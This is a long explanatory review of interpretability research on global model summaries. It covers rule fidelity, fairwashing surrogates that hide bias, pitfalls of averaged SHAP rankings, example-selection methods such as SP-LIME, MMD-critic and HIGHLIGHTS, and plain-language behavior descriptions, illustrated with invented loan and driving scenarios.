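Lage and colleagues suggest that algorithms for learning rules should pay more attention to length and new concepts and less to repetition. Their peer-reviewed version, *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, likewise proposes using the results to decide what such algorithms should penalize. But they treat repetition as equivalent to the overlap that algorithms for learning decision sets penalize, and rules can repeat a condition without overlapping. "Approve if debt is low and income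 is high" and "refuse if debt is low, income is low and there is no guarantor" both contain the condition "debt is low", yet they never apply to the same applicant. Overlap creates ties that the reader can't resolve from the rules, so the small effect of repetition doesn't show that overlap is harmless. The best penalty may also depend on the dataset. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior* (2018), on which Lage also worked, different measures of simplicity seemed to suit people best on different datasets.

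People applying a rule summary spend some of their time finding the right rule on the page. In *Visualizing Rule Sets*, Yuan, Nov and Bertini (2021) gave each of 338 people the same 18 rules in one of four layouts. The ordinary layout listed the rules as text, one after another. The other three gave each feature its own column, so a reader looking for calcium levels had to scan only one column. Two of these also used small graphics, either instead of words or alongside them.

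Some questions gave a person's level of one or more minerals and asked which outcome was most common among the matching rules. People needed over 40 seconds per question with ordinary text and about 19 seconds less with any of the column layouts. Accuracy was close to 100% throughout. Other questions gave the outcome and asked, for instance, which magnesium level was most common among the rules that predict high risk. Columns saved about 7 seconds on these questions, and graphics saved another 2 to 4. Nobody had to predict the model's output for a complete case, so the study measures how quickly people find and compare rules.

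Yuan and colleagues initially used real features from a diabetes dataset, such as age and body mass index. In a pilot study, people could guess the answers by intuition and hardly looked at the rules, so the researchers renamed the features after minerals and invented a disease. Lakkaraju and colleagues used real diseases and symptoms in both of their studies, so some correct answers may have come from general knowledge. That would inflate the scores for every format, so it doesn't by itself explain the differences between formats.

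### From reading the rules to predicting the model

In the 2016 study the decision set was the model itself, so a student who understood the rules could predict most of its outputs. The alien task involved no model. The MUSE summaries described a separate network, but the researchers scored answers against the summary, so the 94.5% measures how accurately people read the summary. How well they would predict the network also depends on how closely the summary matches it.

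An invented calculation puts the two together. Let $a$ be reading accuracy, the share of cases in which a person correctly works out what the summary gives as the output, and let $f$ be the summary's fidelity. Suppose the model has two possible outputs and the person always goes by the summary. The person predicts the model correctly when they read the summary correctly and it agrees with the model. They are also right when they misread it in a case where it disagrees, because the two errors cancel. If the errors are independent, the probability of a correct prediction is

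$$P = af + (1-a)(1-f).$$

Three summaries of different lengths might give these results:

| Summary | Fidelity $f$ | Reading accuracy $a$ | Correct predictions $P$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.80 | 0.98 | 78.8% |
| Medium | 0.95 | 0.95 | 90.5% |
| Long | 1.00 | 0.85 | 85.0% |

The medium summary gives the highest $P$. Its fidelity is 15 points higher than the short summary's, and its reading accuracy is only 3 points lower. The long summary adds another 5 points of fidelity but lowers reading accuracy by 10 more. A small rise in fidelity increases $P$ by $2a-1$ times that rise, and a small rise in reading accuracy increases it by $2f-1$ times that rise. For the short summary these factors are 0.96 and 0.60, so one more point of fidelity increases $P$ as much as 1.6 more points of reading accuracy. For the medium summary both factors are 0.90, so making it slightly longer helps only if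 fidelity rises by more than reading accuracy falls.

The errors may well not be independent, because an unusual case can be both hard to read and badly summarized. The ranking in this example still stays the same. With the medium summary, users predict correctly 90% of the time if the two kinds of error never coincide and 100% if they always do. The short summary stays between 78% and 82%, and the long one stays at 85%.

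The ranking assumes that people read long summaries less accurately. Lage and colleagues found no significant drop in accuracy up to ten lines when people could take their time. If reading accuracy stayed at 95% for the long summary, $P$ would be 95% and the long summary would be best. The best length therefore depends partly on how much time the user has for each case. Leaving rules out also has a drawback that people notice. Lage and colleagues cite a 2013 study of a recommendation system by Kulesza and colleagues, which found complete explanations important for forming accurate mental models.

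The formula also gives a rough estimate of how well people could predict the network from a MUSE summary. Suppose they applied the summary to individual patients as accurately as they answered the questions (94.5%), and its fidelity was between 80% and 85%, the figures that the two papers on this method report at ten conditions per rule. Then they would predict the network correctly for 77% to 81% of patients. In a group that a summary always gets wrong, people who read it more accurately make worse predictions. If $f$ is 0, $P$ is $1-a$, so an officer whose summary omits the guarantor rule will predict the model correctly for the five applicants with guarantors only by misreading the summary.

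People who can predict a model may still use it badly. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran a series of preregistered experiments with 3,800 participants. They showed people functionally identical models that differed only in the number of input features and in whether people could see how the model worked. People were better at predicting the output of a visible model with few features, but they were no better at following it when that was beneficial. Seeing how the model worked also made them worse at noticing and correcting its sizable mistakes, apparently because it gave them too much information to process. An unfaithful summary can't explain this result, because these people saw the model itself.

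### Showing only the relevant part

One way to keep a summary faithful without making users read all of it is to store it in a database and show each user only the part that answers their question. *GLARE* (Vasu and Mangannavar, 2026) does this for image classifiers. It combines local explanations, each of which identifies the objects in a picture that were enough for the classifier's output, into rules for each class. A faithful summary of this kind can run to thousands of rules, far too many for anyone to read.

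A GLARE user types a question, such as what percentage of bedroom images contain both a bed and a wall. A language model turns the question into a database query, usually by filling in one of 24 templates. The system runs the query, and a second language model puts the result into words. The user also sees example images with the relevant objects highlighted. One question was which objects appear with sculptures in living rooms, and the answer was walls in 80% of cases and sofas in 60%.

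Vasu and Mangannavar tested the system only with automated queries and report no user study. The main version returned the right result for 95.2% of 500 test questions of the types it had learned, and for 79.6% when those questions contained spelling mistakes. But it was right on only 35.0% of 300 questions with unfamiliar wording or query types. It got 12% of the informally worded ones right and none of the seven with a double negation.

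When the system couldn't handle a question, it almost always ran a query anyway, typically the closest one it supported. The paper presents this as graceful degradation because the system doesn't crash. But the user may get a fluent answer, with statistics, to a question they didn't ask, and have no way of telling. An error message would probably be better for someone trying to form accurate expectations of a classifier.

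The paper's claim that GLARE makes global summaries easier to use is therefore untested on its intended users. The MUSE study comes closer to testing the idea, because 11 people used its customized summaries to answer questions. However, the researchers had already picked the relevant features, whereas a GLARE user has to think of the right question first.

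## Can a summary agree with the model and still mislead?

Even a summary with very high fidelity can give the wrong reasons for a model's outputs. This happens when features are correlated, because a rule about one feature then picks out nearly the same people as a rule about another.

### A postcode that stands in for a group

Take an invented town with two postcodes, North and South, and two ethnic groups, A and B. A lender's model approves everyone in group A, refuses everyone in group B and ignores postcodes. One hundred people apply:

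| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Group A (approved) | 48 | 2 |
| Group B (refused) | 2 | 48 |

The summary "refuse group B" has a fidelity of 100%, and "refuse applicants from South" has 96%. If the four exceptions moved to the other postcode, both summaries would reach 100%, and an algorithm that fits rules to outputs would have no basis for choosing the true one.

The postcode rule works well for a loan officer who only has to predict the model's outputs for people like these 100. But if a refused applicant from group B moves from South to North, the officer will expect an approval, and the model will refuse again. The rule would also fail if half of each group lived in each postcode, because it would then match the model for only 50 of 100 applicants.

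Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, prove that even a summary with perfect fidelity can mislead. In their proof, two features always have the same value. The model uses the one that people object to, the summary uses the other, and the outputs never differ. They also show how faithful an "acceptable" summary can be, meaning one that omits features people object to and includes those they consider relevant. Let $e$ be the error of the best readable summary of any kind. Let $r$ be the share of cases in which the best acceptable model disagrees with the real one, and $a$ the extra error from having to summarize that substitute model acceptably. The error of the acceptable summary is then at most

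$$e + 2r + a .$$

In the town, $e$ and $a$ are 0 and $r$ is 4%, so the limit is 8%. The postcode rule's actual error is 4%. The better the other features predict group membership, the smaller $r$ becomes and the easier it is to hide what the model does.

### Law students and a biased bail model

Lakkaraju and Bastani tested such summaries on 47 law students, using records of about 32,000 defendants whom US courts had released on bail. The paper calls the students domain experts; 16 reported in-depth knowledge of bail decisions and 31 at least some familiarity. The students first marked which of 37 features a model should use and which it should not. The features they found most objectionable were race and gender, and the most relevant were previous jail terms and previous failures to appear in court.

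The researchers then built a model that used race and gender but neither of the relevant features. The model was itself a two-level set of rules, so they could show it to people directly. To summarize it, they modified MUSE by deleting every candidate condition that mentioned an unwanted feature and adding a term to the score that rewarded each wanted feature.

In the main study, 41 students each saw either the model or one of three summaries, chosen at random. The instructions warned them that the explanation was correlational and not causal. They then answered whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it:

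| What students saw | Race and gender | Jail terms and failures to appear | Fidelity | Would deploy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Included | Absent | 100% | 9.1% |
| Summary 1 | Included | Included | 98.9% | 10% |
| Summary 2 | Absent | Absent | 97.3% | 70% |
| Summary 3 | Absent | Included | 98.2% | 88% |

Trust depended mainly on whether race and gender appeared, and the students' written reasons were consistent with this. Each group had only about ten people, so the percentages represent one, one, seven, and either seven or eight students. The gap between the model and Summary 3 is still too large to attribute to chance, but the gap between Summaries 2 and 3 is not, so it's unclear whether adding relevant features increased trust further.

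The study measured trust, not prediction. A student who applied Summary 3 correctly would predict the model's output for 98% of defendants but be wrong about why it gave those outputs. The students also had nothing else to judge the model by, whereas a court could test the model before using it.

In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) built misleading summaries of this kind for four datasets. Their surrogates were less than half as unfair as the models they described, yet agreed with those models in at least 81% to 96% of cases. They agreed about as often for people whose data the researchers had not used to build the surrogates.

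Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) tested a related effect, but did not repeat the bail study, in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*. They showed 83 people a model that predicted that Black men would fail the bar exam and everyone else would pass. One group saw only the candidate's profile, the prediction and a note on who had developed the model. A second group also saw accuracy statistics, and a third saw those plus charts of the candidate's grades and the results of similar candidates. All of this information was true, but none of it revealed how the model worked. The third group followed the model in 82.6% of cases, compared with 69.5% for the other two, and trusted it more than the first group did. No participant fully identified the two features the model used. Its advertised accuracy was 93.7%, but predicting a pass for everyone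 would have been right 94.8% of the time.

In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025), Kaufman, Endres and colleagues found a similar link between visible bias and trust in studies of local explanations with 818 non-experts. Changing a chart so that people noticed less bias slightly increased their trust, even though the model was just as biased.

### Ranking features by their average importance

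Developers often summarize a model by ranking its features instead of fitting rules. As the documentation for SHAP's *bar plot* explains, the default ranking uses the average size of each feature's local attributions. If $\phi_i(x_k)$ is the attribution of feature $i$ in case $k$, its global importance over $n$ cases is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left|\phi_i(x_k)\right| .$$

Ignoring the sign of attributions keeps positive and negative ones from canceling out. It also removes the direction of every effect, so a user can't predict an output from the ranking alone.

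Averaging can hide a feature that decides the outcome for a few people. Suppose another lender's model starts every applicant at 60 points and approves those who end with at least 50. Half of the applicants apply online, which adds 3 points, and half apply by post, which subtracts 3. One applicant in 100 has a fraud conviction, which subtracts 100 points.

Because the score is a sum, a feature's SHAP value is the number of points it gives this applicant minus the average number it gives (assuming the two features are unrelated). The application method gives 0 points on average, so its SHAP value is always 3 or −3 and its importance is 3. The fraud record gives −1 on average. Its SHAP value is −99 for the applicant with a conviction and +1 for each of the other 99, so its importance is $(99+99)/100 = 1.98$.

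The application method therefore ranks first and the fraud record second, although the application method never changes a decision. Everyone without a conviction ends with 57 or 63 points and gets approved, so the fraud record accounts for every refusal.

More generally, a yes/no feature that applies to a share $p$ of cases and changes such a score by $c$ points has an importance of $2p(1-p)|c|$. A feature that applies to 1% of cases needs an effect about 25 times as large to rank as high as one that applies to half of them.

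Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021), in *Summarize with Caution*, compared this average with three other ways of ranking features. Applied to the invented score, the four give these results:

| Statistic | How it is computed | Application method | Fraud record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute value | Average size of the attributions | 3 | 1.98 |
| Range | Highest attribution minus lowest | 6 | 100 |
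| Typical range | 95th percentile minus 5th percentile | 6 | 0 |
| Frequency at the top | Share of cases in which the feature has the largest attribution | 99% | 1% |

When there are more features, Okeson and colleagues count how often each is among the top three. Only the range ranks the fraud record first. But a single data entry error can also give a feature a large range, so the researchers included the typical range as well.

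The same disagreements occur with real data. Okeson and colleagues trained a model on US census records to predict who earns at least $50,000 a year. Capital loss ranked eighth by mean absolute value but second by range, because a few people had unusually large losses. Capital gain ranked third by mean absolute value but was among the top three features for only 20% of people. Hours worked per week had a lower mean absolute value but was in the top three for 34%. According to the documentation for SHAP's *beeswarm plot*, the default order gives less weight to rare but large effects, but users can sort by the largest attribution instead.

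### Seven developers compare four rankings

Okeson and colleagues first interviewed ten machine learning developers in 2020 about the explanation tools they used. All ten used the averaged ranking somewhere in their work, and some already knew it could mislead. Seven returned for the main study, a one-hour interview about either the census model or a model that predicted the risk of death from medical data.

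Each developer first saw the averaged ranking and plots of every feature's individual attributions. They described what the model had learned, how they would explain it to a non-expert and what they would do next to debug it. They then saw the other three rankings as well and did the same again.

With only the averaged ranking, most developers based their description of the model on its top three to five features. With all four rankings, three developers looked for features that ranked high in every one and became more confident about them. One felt surer that age mattered in the census model. Five looked for disagreements between the rankings. One traced capital gain's high average to outliers. Another noticed patients with a diastolic blood pressure below 20, a barely possible reading that suggested missing or mistyped values.

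The developers also became less sure that they understood the model. One said that the extra rankings had "broadened my confidence intervals" about each feature's importance. The researchers had hoped for this, since the earlier answers were too simple. The first-round plots already contained the information needed for more cautious answers, but it hadn't stood out enough to change the developers' conclusions.

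Comparing rankings helped these developers find things to investigate. Nobody asked them to predict the model's outputs, so it is unknown whether comparing rankings made their expectations more accurate. They all saw the single ranking first, so some of the change may have come from looking at the same model a second time. The notebooks also included suggested uses for each ranking, which the developers mostly followed. Several worried that comparing rankings would take too long in everyday work.

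### Ways to catch a misleading summary

**Changing the inputs** quickly exposes the postcode rule. A developer can change applicants' postcodes, keep everything else the same and see whether the model's output changes. Shuffling each column separately tests all the features at once, because it breaks the correlations between them. In the town, this would reduce the postcode rule's fidelity from 96% to about 50%.

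Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, recommend the same shuffling before averaging SHAP values to rank features. They prove that a feature can have a SHAP value of zero in every real case even though the model's output depends on it. This can happen because SHAP also runs the model on artificial combinations of feature values, and the outputs for those can cancel out the feature's effect on real cases. They also prove that if the value is zero for all the shuffled combinations too, the model's output doesn't depend on that feature, and that a similar guarantee holds for small averages.

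Shuffling also creates applicants who could not exist, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of employment. A summary may disagree with the model about them without misleading anyone about real applicants. Dishonest developers can also exploit artificial cases. Slack and colleagues, in a 2020 paper cited by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, used SHAP's reliance on such cases to make an unfair model look fair.

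Reporting fidelity by subgroup doesn't reveal the problem with the postcode rule if the subgroups are A and B, because the rule is right about 48 of the 50 people in each. Only a breakdown by both group and postcode shows that the rule is wrong about everyone in two of the four cells, and those two cells contain two people each. SHAP's plotting tools can automatically find subgroups whose attributions differ. In the census data, they separate people with high capital gains from the rest. But these aren't necessarily the subgroups that a summary gets wrong.

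**Showing several summaries** would at least help the loan officer see what to check. Someone who sees both "refuse group B" and "refuse applicants from South" can look for an applicant from group B who lives in North. Lakkaraju and Bastani let the six students who had not taken part in the main study explore the bail model through different MUSE summaries, including ones organized by race or gender. Only one of the six trusted the model, but the group was very small and already knew which features to worry about. Aïvodji and colleagues propose reporting how much unfairness varies across all high-fidelity surrogates. From a wide range, an auditor could tell that high fidelity doesn't settle how unfair the model is, but not which summary is correct.

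**Using a model that is its own description** ensures that the stated rules are the real ones, though such a model may be less accurate or too long to read. This worked in the bail study, where only one student who saw the actual model would have deployed it. But someone can know exactly which features a model uses without knowing what they stand in for. If the town's lender used postcodes, "refuse applicants from South" would describe the model perfectly and pass every test with changed inputs. An officer who didn't know where the two groups lived still wouldn't realize that the model refuses 48 of the 50 applicants from group B.

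Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested this with 350 people who judged loan applicants. The model was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, so each feature's exact contribution can be read from its weight. One version was biased against women through a gender feature, and the other through the applicant's university, because some universities were women's colleges. Seeing the contributions helped people notice the unfairness when the feature was gender but not when it was university. With both versions, people who saw the contributions predicted on-time repayment for fewer women than did people who hadn't seen them.

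Some participants later learned that the model was biased and which universities were associated with women. Those who also saw the contributions then recognized the unfairness more often and judged more women likely to repay. But their decisions were not significantly fairer than those of people who saw neither the contributions nor the disclosures.

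## Can a few selected examples show how a model behaves?

A developer can summarize a model by showing users a few cases and what the model did in each, rather than giving them rules or a ranking. Because this summary only repeats the model's outputs, it can't be wrong about them, but it can still mislead users by leaving out other cases.

The choice of cases therefore matters more than their number. If a loan officer looks at five of the 100 applicants, picked at random, there is a 77% chance that none has a guarantor. With 20 applicants, the chance is still 32%. Four well-chosen applicants, one from each row of the loan table, would show every combination that affects the model's output. But whoever picks those four must already know which combinations matter. A selection algorithm doesn't have this information, so it has to choose cases using something it can measure.

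### Covering the important features

SP-LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced together with LIME in 2016, goes by the features in local explanations. It first computes a LIME explanation for every case in the dataset. It stores these in a matrix $W$ with one row per case and one column per feature, where $W_{ij}$ is the size of feature $j$'s weight in the explanation of case $i$, ignoring the sign. For text, the importance of a feature is

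$$I_j=\sqrt{\sum_{i} W_{ij}} .$$

A selection covers a feature if the feature appears in the explanation of at least one selected case. The selection's score is the total importance of the features it covers. The number of cases depends on how many a user is willing to read. Finding the best selection is NP-hard, so SP-LIME adds one case at a time, choosing the one that raises the score most. This always achieves at least 63% of the best possible score.

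Suppose four features have importances of 5, 3, 2 and 4, and there are three cases to choose from:

| Case | Features in its explanation | Score alone | Added score once A is in |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 2 | 8 | – |
| B | 1 and 3 | 7 | 2 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If SP-LIME can pick two cases, it picks A and then C, for a score of 12. A and B, the two cases with the highest individual scores, would together score only 10, and the user would see feature 1 twice but never see feature 4.

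The square root helps rare features. If one feature appears in 50 explanations and another in five, always with the same weight, the common one counts as about three times as important instead of ten. But a selection can cover every feature and still leave out some of what the model does with them. Ana's explanation covers income and debt, and the explanation of an applicant with a guarantor can cover the remaining feature. Adding an applicant whom the model refused for high debt would then not raise the score, because debt is already covered. The officer could see two approvals that cover every feature, and no refusals.

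*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey, notes that SP-LIME can also be slow because it needs an explanation of every case before it can choose which to show. Ribeiro and colleagues needed under three seconds per explanation for a large random forest on a laptop, but about ten minutes for an image network. At ten minutes each, explanations for 1,000 images would take about a week.

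### Do selected cases help more than random ones?

Ribeiro and colleagues tested SP-LIME with the classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" partly by irrelevant words such as "Posting". They trained a second version after removing many of those words from the data. The original was more accurate on newsgroup posts (94.0% against 88.6%) but less accurate on web pages about religion, which neither version had been trained on (57.3% against 69.0%).

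In each condition, 100 people recruited through Mechanical Turk saw both classifiers' explanations side by side, for at most six posts and with at most six words per explanation. They then chose the classifier they thought would do better in the real world. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* reports that 75% chose correctly when the posts were selected at random, and Ribeiro and colleagues report that accuracy was much higher when SP-LIME selected them. In simulations with other classifiers, SP-LIME's advantage over random selection was especially large when the user saw only a few cases.

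In a second experiment, people looked at ten posts per round and marked words that the classifier should ignore. The researchers retrained it without those words and passed it on to new participants, for three rounds. Classifiers corrected using selected posts did better on the religion pages than those corrected using random posts. People who saw selected posts also removed more words on average (200 compared with 157).

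Both experiments used a small text classifier from 2016 and asked people to find faults rather than predict outputs. Knowing something about religion was enough to find the faults.

Another of the paper's experiments shows that the explanations attached to the cases also mattered. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad image classifier that labeled an animal "wolf" if there was snow in the picture and "husky" otherwise. They showed 27 graduate students ten photos with its outputs, including mistakes on a wolf without snow and a husky with snow. From the photos and outputs alone, only 12 of the 27 mentioned snow as something the classifier might be using, even though the two mistakes pointed to the rule. After they saw explanations of the same ten photos, 25 did.

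### Typical cases and exceptions

Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize!*, proposed choosing both prototypes, which are typical cases, and criticisms, which are cases that the prototypes represent badly. Their reason, given in their slides on the paper, is that people tend to overgeneralize from examples.

Their method, MMD-critic, needs a similarity function $k(x,y)$, which is 1 for identical cases and close to 0 for very different ones. It picks prototypes one at a time, favoring cases that resemble many others in the data but not the prototypes it already has. To find criticisms, it compares how similar a case $x$ is on average to all $n$ cases and to the set $S$ of prototypes:

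$$f(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}k(x,x_i)-\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{j\in S}k(x,x_j).$$

The prototypes underrepresent cases like $x$ when $f(x)$ is far above zero and overrepresent them when it is far below zero. MMD-critic picks cases where $f(x)$ is far from zero as criticisms, and gives a bonus for criticisms that differ from each other.

For the loan applicants, let similarity be 1 within a row of the loan table and 0 between rows. With room for two prototypes, the method takes one applicant from each of the two largest groups. The values of $f$ are then:

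| Group | Similarity to all applicants | Similarity to the prototypes | $f$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient income, low debt (50) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Sufficient income, high debt (15) | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Low income, guarantor (5) | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Low income, no guarantor (30) | 0.30 | 0.50 | −0.20 |

The first criticism is another low-income applicant without a guarantor, because that group makes up half of the prototypes but only 30% of the applicants. The second is an applicant with high debt, and the third is one with a guarantor. An officer with time for only two criticisms would again see no applicant with a guarantor. The method gives a group without a prototype a value equal to its share of the data, so it selects examples from small groups late, even though it was designed to find exceptions.

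Kim and colleagues tested the method in a pilot study with four people. Each question showed six groups of animal photos, such as different kinds of fox, and asked which group a new photo belonged to. Random guessing would be right 17% of the time.

| What people saw | Correct | Minutes per question |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes and criticisms | 87.5% | 1.37 |
| Prototypes only | 75% | 1.04 |
| Random photos | 55% | 1.31 |
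| All photos (100 per species) | 56% | 1.86 |

The first three conditions used the same number of photos. People who saw all the photos did no better than those who saw a few random ones, which fits the idea that choice matters more than number. But the evidence is very thin. Jitkrittum (2017), in a talk on the paper that reprints these results, noted the small number of participants. Each person answered 18 scored questions, so if these were evenly divided, each row of the table represents about 18 answers, and the apparent benefit of adding criticisms is about two answers.

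The comparison also doesn't show whether MMD-critic picks good criticisms. One of the paper's NIPS reviewers (2016) objected that participants might have done just as well with randomly chosen criticisms, and another said the study should have included methods for finding outliers. Participants sorted photos into their true categories and did not predict what a model would do, so the study tested how well examples summarize data. In their slides, Kim and colleagues list using the method to evaluate models as future work.

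### Highlights of an agent's behavior

For an agent that acts over time, such as a game player or a self-driving car, one input and one output reveal little. Users need to know its policy, meaning which action it takes in each situation. A policy summary is a short selection of situations that shows how the agent tends to act. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, select situations by how much depends on the agent's choice. They define the importance of a situation $s$ as

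$$I(s)=\max_a Q^{\pi}(s,a)-\min_a Q^{\pi}(s,a),$$

where $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the total future reward that the agent expects if it takes action $a$ now and then follows its policy $\pi$. In the game Pacman, for instance, the best turn at an empty junction might be worth 500 points and the worst 495, for an importance of 5. Next to a ghost, running away might be worth 500 and walking into it 100, for an importance of 400.

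The algorithm selects the five most important situations from 50 of the agent's games. Each becomes a clip of 40 steps, most of them from before the important situation, so that viewers can follow what is happening. Because important situations can look alike, a variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV avoids filling the summary with similar clips. It compares each new situation with the most similar one already in the summary, and replaces that one only if the new situation is more important. Suppose the summary has a ghost chase with an importance of 400 and a power pellet (which makes ghosts edible) with 200. A second chase with an importance of 350 would replace the pellet under the basic algorithm. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV would instead compare it with the first chase and reject it as less important.

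Amir and Amir tested the summaries on three Pacman agents that had different amounts of training and scored 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points on average. Participants saw summaries of two agents at a time, without the scores, and chose one to play on their behalf. They earned ten cents each time they chose the better agent.

In the first study, with 40 people, the odds of a correct choice were 2.4 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips, and 12 times as high as with clips from the start of a game. The opening clips were especially misleading when people compared the best agent with the worst, apparently because the best one took more risks early. The second study, with 48 people, again found an advantage over random clips, with odds about three times as high. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV improved on the basic version only when people compared the two weakest agents, the hardest pair to tell apart.

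People were poor judges of how much they had learned. In the second study, they chose better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but were no more confident. Amir and Amir suspect that viewers don't notice what a short summary omits and so assume they have seen enough.

So viewers could tell which agent played better. Amir and Amir did not ask them to predict an agent's next move, but suggest measuring this in future studies. HIGHLIGHTS is still a standard reference point. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses it to illustrate policy summaries, and *From Actions to Words* (2025) uses it as the baseline in a user study of written summaries.

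### Important situations are not ordinary ones

HIGHLIGHTS leaves out routine behavior by design, so viewers have to guess at it. *I Don't Think So* (2021) points out that two agents of very different ability may act alike in the situations that matter most to both, which would make their summaries look alike.

Suppose two driving agents each face 1,000 situations, ten of them dangerous. Both brake correctly in all ten. In the remaining 990, the first agent stays in its lane, while the second changes lanes needlessly 40% of the time. The two would look the same in clips of the ten dangerous situations. A viewer who expected both to brake for danger and otherwise stay in lane would predict the first agent perfectly, but would be right about the second in only 604 of the 1,000 situations.

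Whether a few selected examples are enough depends on what the viewer needs to predict. Suppose 10 of 1,000 driving situations are dangerous, and a wrong expectation does 500 times as much harm in a dangerous situation as in an ordinary one. The dangerous situations then account for 83% of the possible harm, so a summary that covers only those is worthwhile. But a passenger who wants to know what the daily commute will be like needs the other 990.

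Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, directly compared showing people important situations, selected by HIGHLIGHTS, with showing them frequent ones. Participants had to identify each agent's top priority, such as eating ghosts or eating pellets. The researchers report that HIGHLIGHTS helped in Pacman, but don't claim the same benefit in their other environment, a highway simulator. They also tested HIGHLIGHTS combined with a local explanation. The task suits HIGHLIGHTS because an agent's priorities probably show most clearly when it has something to gain or lose. The results don't show whether seeing frequent situations helps people predict routine behavior better.

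For Pacman, Septon and colleagues also redefined importance as the gap in value between the best and second-best actions. Amir and Amir had pointed out that when there are many possible actions, the worst may be one that no agent would ever take, which makes the gap between best and worst a poor measure of importance. A more serious problem is that the values come from the agent itself. A badly trained agent may not recognize a dangerous situation, and HIGHLIGHTS could then leave it out, so the viewer would miss the moments in which the agent is least reliable.

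For choosing between two agents, *I Don't Think So* proposes selecting situations where they disagree. For the two driving agents, those would be the needless lane changes. The method requires a second agent for comparison, and the differences it highlights may not be typical of either agent.

Showing the most common behavior can also mislead. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) tested summaries of agent teams on 20 people. The baseline showed each agent's most likely sequence of tasks side by side, and people answered questions about coordination less accurately with it than with the paper's own method. The researchers suggest that the baseline may mislead because combining each agent's most likely behavior does not always give the team's most likely behavior. Suppose two robots go left and right in 40% of runs, right and left in another 40%, and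 both left in 20%. Each robot goes left 60% of the time, so a side-by-side summary would show both going left, which is the rarest of the three outcomes. This study used graphs instead of selected clips, so it did not retest HIGHLIGHTS.

### How far does an example reach?

Even a representative example doesn't show which other cases the model treats the same way. Suppose the loan officer sees that the model approved Ana, who has debt of 20%, and refused an applicant with the same income and debt of 35%. The limit could be anywhere in between. Seeing one applicant approved at 29% and another refused at 31% would narrow it to that range, but SP-LIME, MMD-critic and HIGHLIGHTS do not search for such pairs.

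Selected examples also don't show how often an event happens. In the second Pacman study, people often justified their choice by citing a single event, such as ghosts catching the weakest agent in one clip. The clips came from 50 games, and a viewer couldn't tell whether the agent got caught like this in every game or only once. Amir and Amir recommend telling viewers how likely each situation is, so that they don't give one event too much or too little weight.

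People can draw different conclusions from the same clip, depending on how they reason about it. If a clip shows a car slowing down when a ball rolls into the road, one viewer might infer a goal, such as avoiding collisions, and expect the car to slow down for a dog too. Another might expect the car to repeat what it did in similar situations, and may not consider a dog similar. Researchers model the first kind of reasoning as inverse reinforcement learning, which infers goals from actions, and the second as imitation learning, which copies actions from similar cases.

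Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, studied what happens when a summary assumes the wrong kind of viewer. In simulations, they reconstructed an agent's policy from selected examples. The reconstructions were worse when the examples had been selected for a different kind of reasoning from the one used to reconstruct the policy. In an experiment with people, participants reasoned differently in different contexts, and matching the selection to their reasoning could improve their performance. A developer who selects clips for viewers who infer goals may therefore leave other viewers with wrong expectations, even if every clip is accurate and the selection is the best possible for its intended audience.

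## Do plain-language descriptions of behavior help users anticipate errors?

People who watch selected clips have to work out what the clips have in common, but a developer who already knows can write it down, such as "the system is often wrong on blurred images". Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, call such statements "behavior descriptions" and define them as details of how an AI performs on a subgroup of cases.

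A rule surrogate for the loan model might include "the model approves anyone with a guarantor". A behavior description might be "four in ten of the seasonal workers it approves don't repay", which helps a loan officer predict the model's errors instead of its outputs. A developer needs to know who repaid to write the description, but not to build the surrogate.

The distinction isn't strict, because Cabrera and colleagues also count typical outputs as behavior. One of their examples is a captioning system that often describes mountain climbing as skiing. Someone who knows this can predict both the output and the error. The researchers recommend keeping descriptions short, limiting them to common or serious problems, and telling users what to do about each one. Developers can't always fix the problems, because repairing one fault in a neural network may introduce others, and suitable new training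 data can be expensive.

### Warnings attached to the difficult cases

Cabrera and colleagues recruited 225 people through Mechanical Turk and excluded 16, mostly for failing an attention check. Each person either told genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, classified satellite images, or identified birds. For each task, 25 people worked alone, 25 saw an AI's answers, and 25 saw the answers and descriptions of the AI's behavior.

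The AI was a mock-up, so the researchers could control how many errors each person saw. It was wrong on one of 20 ordinary cases, three of five cases of one difficult type, and four of five of another. Its overall accuracy was 73%, although the instructions gave it as 90%. The descriptions appeared only next to the ten difficult cases. They gave the AI's accuracy for that type of case, such as 20%, or named two classes that the AI often confused.

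| Task | Difficult types | Accuracy with AI and descriptions, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | Under 50 words; more than three exclamation marks | 6 to 22 points higher |
| Satellite images | Clouds and glaciers; meadows and golf courses | No significant difference |
| Birds | Two kinds of wren; two kinds of woodpecker | 0 to 16 points higher |

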